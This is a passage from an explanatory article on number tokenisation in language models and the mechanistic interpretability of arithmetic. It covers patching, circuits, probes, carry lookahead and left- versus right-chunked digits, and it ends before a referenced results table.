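# Number tokenisation and the single-token restriction in mechanistic studies of arithmetic

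## How do language models split numbers into tokens, and how are circuits found?

Number tokenisation is the splitting of written numbers into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and predicts. A model such as GPT-2 or Llama 3 receives a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A separate procedure, the tokeniser, splits the text using rules that developers set before they train the model. The rules for numbers differ between models. For example, 347 is one token in Meta's Llama 3 and three tokens, one per digit, in Google's Gemma 2.

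The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its output. Arithmetic is a common test case because the prompts are short and the right answer is known. Most mechanistic studies of arithmetic follow a single-token restriction, which requires every operand (a number that the operation acts on, such as 347 in 347 + 231), and usually the answer, to be one token in the model under study. Whether a prompt meets this restriction depends on the tokeniser.

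### Vocabularies and byte-pair encoding

The simplest tokeniser gives every character its own token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial from the teaching group fast.ai, describes one for a text with 65 distinct characters. A lookup table turns each character into an integer, so the first 1,000 characters become 1,000 tokens. This keeps the vocabulary small but produces long sequences, which take more computation to process, so developers of large models prefer tokens that cover more text.

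Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to choose a language model's tokens. It starts from single bytes and counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large sample of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the count and join until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, about 50,000 in GPT-2. The tokeniser splits new text by applying the same joins in the order it learned them, which keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into several tokens.

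This procedure treats digits like any other characters. If a 1 is often followed by a 9 in the sample, because so many years start that way, then 19 becomes a token, and later joins can produce tokens for whole years. A number that people seldom write doesn't get its own token. Buckley (2024), a software engineer at Google, notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have single tokens for small numbers, for the years from about 1930 to 2020 and for round values such as 10000. According to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a little over 900 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token in GPT-2.

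The tokeniser splits the remaining numbers wherever its learned joins leave a boundary. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) gives three consecutive numbers as an example: 2249 becomes `2` and `249`, 2250 becomes `22` and `50`, and 2251 becomes `225` and `1`. The first token counts thousands in 2249, hundreds in 2250 and tens in 2251. A model trained on such text can't rely on a fixed relation between a token's position and its place value.

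### One token per digit, or up to three digits at a time

According to Buckley, most developers from GPT-3.5 onwards stopped using pure byte-pair encoding for numbers and adopted one of two regular schemes. A digit-level tokeniser has ten number tokens and splits 347 into `3`, `4` and `7`. A multi-digit tokeniser has a token for every string of up to three digits, which makes 1,110 number tokens (10 + 100 + 1,000) because strings with leading zeros, such as `07` and `007`, count separately.

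The second scheme still splits numbers with more than three digits, and the tokeniser can start from either end. Starting from the left splits 1000 into `100` and `0`, while starting from the right splits it into `1` and `000`, the same place people put the comma. Splitting from the right always puts the boundaries at the same place values, which is relevant to how a model handles carries.

Whether a number is multi-token therefore depends on the tokeniser. Gemma 2 splits every number from 10 upwards into several tokens, while Llama 3 does so only from 1,000 upwards.

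Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use 347 + 231 = 578 to compare digit-level and multi-digit tokenisation. With a digit-level tokeniser, the model reads eight tokens, `3` `4` `7` `+` `2` `3` `1` `=`, and writes three. It predicts `5`, `7` and `8` in turn, taking each predicted digit as additional input for the next. With a multi-digit tokeniser, it reads four tokens, `347` `+` `231` `=`, and writes `578` in one step. They call the first scheme "fragmented" and the second "holistic", and they caution that the holistic case is an idealisation; real tokenisers differ by degree in how coarsely they split numbers.

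Several other papers record which models use which scheme. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does so for the four models it tests. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) sorts the larger model families by scheme. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how many integers from 0 to 999 are single tokens in each of eight pretrained models.

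| Year | Models | How numbers split | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | By frequency; 819 of the integers 0–999 are single tokens | Fu and colleagues |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | By frequency | Buckley |
| 2022 | PaLM | One token per digit | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| 2022–2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Up to three digits, from the left | Buckley |
| 2023 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral | One token per digit | Buckley |
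| 2023 | Claude 2.1 | By frequency | Buckley |
| 2023 | Mamba-2.8B | 877 of the integers 0–999 are single tokens | Fu and colleagues |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | Up to three digits, from the left; all of 0–999 are single tokens | Buckley; Fu and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Up to three digits, from the left | Buckley |
| 2024 | Claude 3 | Up to three digits, from the right (inferred) | Buckley |
| 2024 | Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 | One token per digit | Baeumel and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues |
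| 2024 | OLMo 2 | Multi-digit tokens | Baeumel and colleagues |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | All of 0–999 are single tokens | Fu and colleagues |
| 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight models) | Tokens for all numbers of one to three digits | Dutulescu and colleagues |

Some entries are better supported than others. Those from Fu and colleagues are counts, while most of the others are authors' descriptions of tokenisers they did not build. The entry for Claude 3 is an inference, because Anthropic does not publish its tokeniser. Buckley asked the model to copy "1000" and capped the length of its reply. It returned "1" with a cap of two tokens and "1000" with a cap of three. This fits a tokeniser that splits the number from the right, into "1" and "000", plus one unexplained extra token before the number.

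The newest entry dates from 2025, and later models in a family may split numbers differently. Meta, for example, went from single digits in Llama 2 to three-digit chunks in Llama 3. For a newer open-weight model, it is safer to run 347 through its tokeniser and count the tokens. OpenAI offers a Python library, tiktoken, for its own models. Simon Willison found that it contains five tokenisation schemes, one of which is used by both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

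### Which numbers are single tokens in GPT-2?

Interpretability researchers have studied GPT-2 more than almost any other model, but they disagree about how it tokenises numbers. Mueller and colleagues state that GPT-2 tokenises numeric answers as single tokens. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) states that the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B "do not represent most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens". Fu and colleagues report 819 single-token integers between 0 and 999.

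At most ten of the 819 single-token integers have one digit, so at least 809 of the 990 two- and three-digit numbers, or 82%, are single tokens when no space precedes them. The claim by Rai and colleagues is wrong for these numbers. The statement in *MIB* is right for the prompts it concerns. Their operands have at most two digits, so no answer exceeds 99 + 99 = 198, and *Integer tokenization is insane* reports that GPT-2 has a token for every integer up to 521. The statement is not true of GPT-2 in general, since 181 of the first thousand integers are split into multiple tokens.

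A leading space does not explain the conflict for two-digit numbers. GPT-2's tokeniser attaches a space to whatever follows it, so "47" and " 47" are different tokens, and the 819 are all tokens without the space. Numbers in running text normally follow a space, so the blog post *bpe blues +* tested every numeral from 0 to 9999 with a space in front. It found that those with one or two digits were still single tokens.

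A count of bare numbers does not show how many three-digit numbers have a single token that includes the space before them. For "most" to be true of two- and three-digit numbers together, fewer than about 400 of the 900 three-digit numbers could have such a token. This uncertainty also affects *MIB*, because about half of all sums of two numbers below 100 have three digits.

None of this changes which experiments make sense. The example prompts in Rai and colleagues' paper, such as 10 + 50 = 60, contain only two-digit numbers, and GPT-2 has single tokens for all of those in either form. Their description does fit Qwen, whose tokeniser splits every number from 10 upwards. They had a better reason to leave GPT-2 out of their arithmetic experiments, because it scored 0.0% on every kind of addition prompt they tried. Mueller and colleagues measured GPT-2 at 0% on addition and 10% on subtraction.

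### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input tokens to a probability for each possible next token. In Llama 3, the prompt `27+64=` has four tokens, `27`, `+`, `64` and `=`, and the correct next token is `91`.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which is a list of several thousand numbers learned in training. This gives four vectors, one per position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ changes it in two moves:

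$$h' = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attention}(h^{(l)}), \qquad h^{(l+1)} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes, for every position, weights over that position and the earlier ones. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream at that position. At `=`, a head with a large weight on `64` copies information about the second operand to the end of the prompt. The vector at `27` contains no information about 64, because positions receive nothing from later ones.

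The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, consists of thousands of neurons and acts on each position separately. Each neuron measures how closely the residual stream matches a pattern of learned weights, then adds a multiple of a second learned vector back to the stream. A closer match gives a larger multiple. For example, one neuron might be active at `=` whenever the second operand is in the sixties, and its output might raise the probability of a certain range of answers.

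After the last layer the model compares the vector at `=` with every token in the vocabulary. Each token $t$ gets a score, its logit $z_t$, and the logits become probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

If the model adds correctly, `91` is the most likely next token, and the whole calculation takes one forward pass. In Gemma 2, the same prompt has six tokens, and the first pass produces only the `9`. A second pass, with the `9` added to the input, produces the `1`.

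### Activation patching and counterfactual prompts

Activation patching is the standard way to find which heads and neurons do the adding. It needs a second prompt, called the counterfactual prompt, which is usually the same problem with other operands. For example, Mueller and colleagues pair a question about 27 and 64 with one about 42 and 29, whose sum is 71.

The experimenter runs the model on `42+29=` and stores the activations of every component. They then run it on `27+64=`, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head at `=`, with its stored value from the first prompt and let the rest of the network run normally. They measure the effect by the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of `91` minus the logit of `71`. A sharp fall means that the head carried something the answer depends on, while almost no change means that it carries little that distinguishes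 the two problems.

Researchers can also set the component to zero or add noise to it. Using a value from a real prompt keeps the patched run closer to normal operation, because the network could have produced that value.

What the experiment can detect depends on the counterfactual, because a component that behaves identically on both prompts will show no effect. Two new random operands change nearly everything about the sum. *MIB* also includes narrower changes, each of which isolates a different part of the calculation. Replacing 27 with 24 changes one operand's ones digit and makes the answer 88. Replacing the operands with 21 and 60 removes the carry from the ones to the tens. The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. This requirement causes problems with multi-token numbers.

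### From patching to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a particular task. Mueller and colleagues describe the model as a graph whose nodes are typically attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. A circuit for addition is a small part of that graph that still turns 27+64= into 91.

Patching every edge in turn requires one forward pass per edge. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, according to Rai and colleagues, and the larger models in their study have about a million. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects with gradients, a shortcut that goes by the name of attribution patching. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the estimate is

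$$(a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $a'_u$ its output on the counterfactual, $a_v$ the input to $v$, and $m$ the logit difference. The first factor measures how much the edge's signal differs between the two prompts, and the second how sensitive the answer is to that signal. A few passes give scores for all edges at once, at the price of treating a curved relationship as a straight line. A refinement with integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. The researcher then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, commonly 80% or more.

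### Faithfulness

The measure of "enough" is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, which here means overwritten with counterfactual values. *MIB* defines it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ is the logit difference of the full network, $m(C)$ that of the circuit with the rest ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the network with all components ablated. Suppose the full model puts `91` eight units above `71`. With every component ablated it is in effect solving 42+29=, and the difference might be −6. A circuit that reaches 7 then has a faithfulness of (7 + 6) / (8 + 6), or 0.93. Scores can exceed 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and they can fall below 0.

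A single faithfulness score also depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. To account for this, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, the best gradient-based method scored 0.99 on this measure, compared with 0.25 for a random choice of edges.

High faithfulness does not establish that a circuit implements a single mechanism, however. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mix of addition prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found from addition prompts alone also scored 0.92 on addition, but −0.17 on the boxes. The mixed circuit evidently combined parts of two mechanisms, but its faithfulness on either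 task did not reveal this. A faithful circuit for addition could likewise contain several mechanisms that handle different sums.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. To test whether the ones digit of the answer is present at `=`, a researcher collects the residual stream at that position for many addition prompts, labels each vector with the correct digit (1 for 27+64=), and trains a classifier on some of the vectors. Its accuracy on the rest, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, shows how well the digit can be recovered. Repeating this at each layer shows where the digit first appears. Linear probes are the most common because a more powerful classifier might compute the digit from the operands instead of reading it from the activations.

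Fu and colleagues apply linear probes to the embeddings of number tokens and report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%. In Llama-3-8B, the probe recovers a number's last digit with a kappa of 100% but predicts its remainder after division by 7 no better than chance, so the embeddings evidently do not hold every fact about a number in a form that a linear classifier can read.

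A probe that finds the ones digit at `=` shows that the information is there, but later layers may not use it. To test whether the answer depends on it, an experimenter has to patch the activation and check whether the output changes from `91` to another number.

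## What must a model compute differently when a number spans several tokens?

Llama 3 looks up a single embedding for 347, which training can fill with information about that number. Gemma 2 looks up three, one per digit, and uses the same three for 743. The two numbers differ only in the order of their tokens, so the network has to work out the value during the forward pass. Producing an answer such as 578 is also harder, because Gemma 2 writes the digits from left to right, one per forward pass, while carries in addition move from right to left.

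### Place value

The 3 in 347 stands for 300 because two digits follow it. In 34 it stands for 30, and in 3471 for 3,000. A position receives no information from later positions, so the vector at `3` is identical in all three cases, in every layer. The vector at `7` can include information from all three digits, but the number might still continue, so the place values remain ambiguous until the `+`.

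A model could cope with this by keeping a running value $v$. For each new token with $m$ digits and value $c$, it would compute

$$v_{\text{new}} = 10^m\, v_{\text{old}} + c.$$

With one token per digit, $m$ is always 1, and the value of 347 builds up from 3 to 34 to 347. If the tokeniser cuts three digits at a time from the left, 8302 becomes `830` and `2`, and the model has to multiply 830 by 10. In 830215, it has to multiply 830 by 1,000. Cutting from the right turns 8302 into `8` and `302`. Every token after the first then has three digits, so the factor is always 1,000.

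Addition doesn't strictly need the running value. At `=`, the model can attend to both operands, and attention heads could find the hundreds digits by counting back from the end of each. They have to count from the end because operands can differ in length. In 47 + 231, for example, the 4 is added to the 3, not the 2. With or without the running value, attention has to combine information that a model with a token for 347 receives in one vector.

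### How models assemble words from several tokens

Most of the evidence on this kind of assembly comes from words. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage process by which Llama 2 7B handles words that its tokeniser splits. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a word attends strongly to the word's earlier tokens, but from layer 3 onwards it largely ignores them. The MLPs then add a vector for the whole word to the residual stream at the last token. Kaplan and colleagues call the store of these vectors an inner lexicon, because it contains words that have no token of their own.

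In one experiment, they split words that have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In the best layer, the closest match was the whole word in more than 80% of cases. For words without their own token, they copied the vector at the last piece into a prompt for repeating a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. It failed to reproduce about 23% of the words with vectors from any layer, so the lexicon seems to have gaps.

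They also tested whether the MLPs cause the assembly. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they deleted the MLP updates that carried the whole word. This affected only about 5% of the layers but cut the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found signs of the same process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other positions. They suggest that the model overwrites the pieces once it has a representation of the whole. At the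 end of "Star Wars", for example, a representation of the film would replace those of the two separate words.

### Do numbers go through the same process?

Neither study answers this question. Kaplan and colleagues worked with words. Feucht and colleagues excluded dates, quantities, percentages and other numeric classes from their test on names, reasoning that models might assemble them differently. Their test on words split Wikipedia articles at spaces, which would include numbers, but they report no separate result for numbers.

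There is good reason to expect models to process multi-token numbers differently from multi-token words. Lookup requires a stored entry for each number, and there are 900,000 six-digit numbers, most of which rarely appear in training. Lookup might work for years and round figures, but it can't be the general method. Llama 2 can discard the pieces `n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern` once it has "northeastern", but discarding a number's digits would do harm because addition works on them.

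Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested numbers directly. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens, up to about $10^{18}$, into news articles and tried to read every three-digit chunk of the number from the vector at its last token. Their probe exploits an earlier finding that models represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. It gives each candidate value $r$ from 0 to 999 the score

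$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + \omega_j r)\,(Wx)_j,$$

where $x$ is the vector from the model and training sets the matrix $W$ and the amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $\omega_j$ of each wave.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes of this kind identified the second-to-last chunk with 99% accuracy. Attention evidently gathers the parts of a number at its final token, where they can still be decoded. But accuracy falls quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and is close to zero for the chunk five places back.

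The choice of probe may explain some of the apparent contrast between this result and erasure. Štefánik and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, a general-purpose method that translates a model's internal vectors into predictions over its vocabulary. It could recover number chunks from at most two places back, and then with only 50% accuracy. The probes in the erasure study were general-purpose too, so they might have missed number chunks that were still present. The result also comes from a model with three-digit chunks, so it doesn't show how Gemma 2 or Qwen gathers the digits of a nine-digit number, which takes up nine tokens instead of three. As with any probe, finding the chunks at the last token doesn't show that the model uses them for arithmetic.

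### Writing the answer from the left

Splitting a number into several tokens also changes what the model must compute at `=`. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models with different tokenisers therefore learn different tasks. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 must compute all of 578 in one forward pass, while Gemma 2 needs only the 5 and can leave the other two digits to later passes.

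Gemma 2's three passes differ in difficulty. The last digit is the easiest, because it requires only adding the ones digits, and nothing can carry into it. The first digit depends on everything to its right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the ones digits add up to 12, which produces a carry into the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry brings them to 10 and produces another carry into the hundreds. A model that misses this second carry writes 3 instead of 4 as the first digit. Lookahead means working out such carries before writing the digits to the right.

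For random three-digit operands, it is easy to calculate how often this matters. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of tens digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and always send a carry to the hundreds. Ten pairs add up to exactly 9 and pass on a carry only if one arrives from the ones, which happens in 45% of cases. The chance of a carry into the hundreds is therefore

$$0.45 + 0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.495.$$

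A model that ignored carries would get the first digit wrong almost half the time. Checking the tens digits is enough to determine whether there is a carry into the first digit, unless they add up to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. In longer numbers, checking the next two digits leaves 1% of cases undecided, and each further digit divides that share by ten.

A model that looks one digit ahead makes even fewer errors. If it assumes no carry whenever the tens digits add up to 9, it gets the first digit wrong only when the tens add up to 9 and the ones carry, which happens in 4.5% of all problems. Its accuracy on the first digit is therefore 95.5%, which leaves little error for further training to correct.

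### The one-digit lookahead rule

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that pretrained models do exactly this: they look one digit ahead and no further. Let $t$ be the sum of the operands' digits at the next place to the right, and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could arrive there, which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. Under their rule, the model picks the carry at random from

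$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The two values usually agree, and then the rule gives the right carry. For two operands they differ only at $t = 9$.

In a revised version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues tested the rule on Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, which have digit-level tokenisers, and on Llama 3 8B. They first trained linear probes on the residual stream just before the model writes the hundreds digit of a sum. In Mistral and Gemma 2 9B, the probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit to some extent, but their accuracy on the ones digit stayed below 24% in every layer. In Llama 3, which has to write the whole answer at once, the probes recovered all three digits.

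They then sorted problems by how the carry arises, with 100 of each kind, and measured how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Tens digits | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry anywhere | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Below 9, carry from the ones | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
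| Exactly 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Exactly 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The digit-level models make nearly all their errors where the rule predicts them. Llama 3 makes almost none, because a three-digit sum fits in one of its tokens.

The errors also show how later passes build on earlier ones. After wrongly starting 246 + 155 with a 3, the models tend to continue to 391, not 301. After wrongly starting 256 + 142 with a 4, they tend to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as the models keeping the result close to the true sum when they can no longer change the first digit. A researcher who scores each digit separately will therefore count one mistaken carry as two or three wrong digits.

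### Does the lookahead really stop at one digit?

The same table gives a reason to doubt the strict form of the rule, because all three models must get some information from the ones digits. A model without that information would have to treat the last two kinds of problem alike. If it added a carry in 60% of them, it would be right on 60% of the problems that need a carry and 40% of those that don't. The two accuracies would add up to 100% however often it added a carry. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. Baeumel and colleagues explain Gemma 2 9B's 94% on problems that need a carry by a tendency to add one when unsure, but that tendency alone would push its accuracy on the other kind below 50%, and it scored 80%.

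The probes don't rule this out. They tested whether the model represents the ones digit of the answer, which has ten possible values. But the ones column affects the hundreds digit only through whether it produces a carry, which is a yes-or-no question. A model could represent the carry without representing the ones digit, so a probe trained on the carry would be a better test.

Overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-operand problems, but they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, the sum is 9 in 10% of cases, not 5%, so guessing at random in those cases gives an accuracy of 95%. The best possible guesses would raise this only to about 96%. Two models exceed that limit. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8% without an example in the prompt, and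 Baeumel and colleagues reported 97.1% for the older Gemma 7B in the first version of their paper. Mistral (94.0%) and Gemma 2 2B (92.2%) are below the limit.

The rule predicts that accuracy falls steeply as operands are added, because larger carries make the next digit ambiguous more often. With four operands a carry can be as large as 3, so the next digit is ambiguous whenever the sum there ends in 7, 8 or 9. With random digits this happens 30% of the time, and guessing at random in those cases gives 85% accuracy. Each further operand lowers accuracy by another five points, down to 55% for ten. The paper's figures, which also assume equally likely sums, are 88% for four operands and 55% for ten. Baeumel and colleagues report that the digit-level models follow this curve closely but fall below it at eight to ten operands, perhaps because such long sums are rare in training data.

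The curve is an upper limit only for models that guess the carry at random, though they treat it as a limit for any model that looks one digit ahead. The possible carries are not equally likely. If the tens digits of four numbers add up to 17, for example, only a carry of 3 from the ones would change the hundreds digit, and the probability of that carry is about 2%. A model that looked one digit ahead and always chose the likelier carry would get about 95% of four-operand problems right, not 85%. A short lookahead alone therefore doesn't explain why accuracy falls as far as it does. The models may also be bad at estimating which carry is likely, or may make mistakes unrelated to lookahead when adding several digits.

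### A circuit for the carry

The most direct evidence for the lookahead is an intervention in Gemma 2 9B. *Modular Arithmetic* had identified a large group of MLP neurons associated with the hundreds digit of the answer, a smaller group for the tens and none for the ones. Both groups are active while the model writes the hundreds digit, one pass before it writes the tens. Baeumel and colleagues suspected that the tens group supplies the carry.

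They tested this with activation patching on 200 pairs of problems. In one pair, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, where the tens don't carry, but replaced the values of the tens neurons in layers 28 to 31 with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens do carry. If these neurons supply the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. The probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points on average, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points.

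The second problem's answer starts with 8, so if the patch had transferred the hundreds digit itself, the probability of 8 would have risen. Instead, almost all the lost probability went to the original digit plus one. Gemma 2 9B therefore looks ahead to the tens, using neurons that researchers can locate. The experiment doesn't test whether information about the ones arrives by another route, though the model's accuracy on sums of 9 suggests it does.

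### Three-digit tokens and the carry between them

Three-digit tokens reduce the number of carries a model has to anticipate, but don't eliminate them. In Llama 3, 231234 + 124514 becomes `231` `234` `+` `124` `514` `=`, and the answer is written as `355` then `748`. Before writing the first answer token, the model has to work out whether 234 + 514 produces a carry, because a carry would change that token's last digit, here the second 5 in `355`.

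Baeumel and colleagues repeated their test at this boundary. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy on the thousands digit was 79% when nothing carried, 67% when the hundreds digits produced a carry on their own, and 48% when the hundreds digits added up to 9 and passed on a carry from the tens. They report the same pattern for the 8B model and conclude that the one-digit lookahead doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

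The evidence for this is weaker than for the digit-level models. The test has no problems in which the hundreds add up to 9 and nothing carries. Without them, it can't distinguish a model that ignores the lower digits from one that often misses carries between tokens. The fall from 79% to 67% on plain carries suggests that Llama 3 70B misses some of these carries, but the model also makes many errors when there are no carries. Still, the experiment shows that Llama 3, which is almost perfect on three-digit sums, has trouble with carries as soon as the answer needs a second token.

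### Why it matters where the chunks begin

Three-digit tokens bring a further problem that digit-level tokenisers don't have. The chunks of the two operands and of the answer may cover different places. Take 8302 + 3529 = 11831, first with the numbers cut from the right:

`8` `302` + `3` `529` = `11` `831`

The chunks add separately. The second pair gives 302 + 529 = 831 and the first gives 8 + 3 = 11. In other problems a carry may pass between them, but each chunk of the answer still comes from one pair of chunks in the operands. Cut from the left, the same sum looks like this:

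`830` `2` + `352` `9` = `118` `31`

Now the first pair adds up to 1182, but the first token of the answer is `118`. The final 2 has to move into the next token, where it counts as 20. The second pair gives 2 + 9 = 11, and 20 + 11 gives the second token, `31`, which therefore depends on both pairs.

The misalignment occurs because the answer has one more digit than the operands. In 5302 + 3529 = 8831, where the answer also has four digits, splitting from the left gives `530` `2` + `352` `9` = `883` `1`. The first tokens add up to 882, the second to 11, and the carry turns 882 into 883. So the model has to work out how long the answer will be before it can tell which digits belong in the first token.

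### Chunk direction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect in OpenAI's 2023 models, whose tokeniser splits numbers from the left. They gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with operands of seven to nine digits, so that every operand had three tokens. OpenAI's interface accepts only text, so they couldn't choose the tokens directly and instead wrote the numbers with commas. No token combines digits with a comma, so 8,302,080 splits where it would if the tokeniser worked from the right.

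With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the problems right without commas and 97.8% with them. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well, which suggests that commas did not help just because people often write large numbers with them. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. Singh and Strouse tested whether this explained the improvement by putting separators where the left-hand cut splits the number and, separately, by adding spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change closed the gap.

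They then generated 1,300 problems with controlled lengths. When the answer was as long as one of the operands, splitting numbers into tokens from the left or from the right gave similar accuracy. When the answer was longer, accuracy with splitting from the left fell to 8.25%. Apart from a few malformed answers, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, and every wrong answer had the wrong fourth digit. The number of carries made no clear difference.

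Singh and Strouse found this pattern surprising and left its mechanism open, but the misalignment suggests an explanation. When the first pair of chunks sums to a four-digit number such as 1182, the first token holds only 118, and the 2 becomes the first digit of the second token, which is the fourth digit of the answer. If GPT-3.5 lost that digit and guessed, it would be right about 10% of the time, close to the 8.25% they measured. The wrong digits were also spread fairly evenly, with only a slight preference for being off by one, whereas a missed carry would always have made the digit one too low.

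Missed carries do seem to explain many of the remaining errors. With the right-hand cut, GPT-3.5 failed on 25 of the 1,300 problems, and in 24 of those it was off by one in the last digit of a token. A carry from the next token would change that digit, and Llama 3 did badly on the same digit in *The Lookahead Limitation*.

GPT-3.5 could also convert between the two formats when prompted to. When the examples in the prompt repeated each problem with commas before solving it, accuracy was close to that for problems written with commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The operands themselves had to appear in aligned chunks, which suggests that the model didn't regroup the digits within a forward pass.

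The effect was smaller in more capable models. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 84.4% without commas and 98.9% with them, and the gap narrowed further in the June version. It widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. They suggest that scale helps a model overcome awkward tokenisation.

Later work turned from the direction of chunking to whether to chunk at all. Dutulescu and colleagues cite controlled experiments from 2024 in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic. With one digit per token, an extra digit in the answer can't shift the token boundaries. But a carry may then cross a boundary at every digit instead of every third.

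## Does the split of the operands or of the answer change what a model learns?

Comparing Gemma 2 with Llama 3 can't separate the effect of splitting the operands from the effect of splitting the answer, because a pretrained language model uses one tokeniser for both input and output. Gemma 2, for example, reads 347 as three tokens and also writes 578 as three. The two models also differ in architecture and training text. To separate the two effects, researchers have to train models from scratch, and two studies from 2026 did so with addition. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues independently varied the tokenisation of the operands and of the answer. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues compared addition of single-token numbers with addition of multi-token numbers.

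Earlier work on ordinary text gave some reason to expect tokenisation of the input and of the output to have different effects. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) describes language models with separate input and output vocabularies. Enlarging only the input vocabulary kept improving the models, while a larger output vocabulary could harm the smaller ones.

### Four versions of three-digit addition

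Baeumel and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. The vocabulary had 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. A digit-level model needs only the first ten integers, so they could switch either side of the equation between digits and whole numbers without changing the network. No sum exceeded 999, and shorter numbers got leading zeros, so 47 became 047. The training loss covered only the tokens after the equals sign.

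Some researchers wrote every number backwards, with the ones digit first, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries then move in the same direction as the writing. The model can write the ones digit without first working out a carry, and when it gets to the tens, it can work out the carry from the ones digits of both operands, which it can still read.

They trained 180 models for each of the four combinations, using ten random seeds for each of 18 settings of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They selected five checkpoints (saved model states) per combination, and the table gives the checkpoints' average scores on 500 unseen problems.

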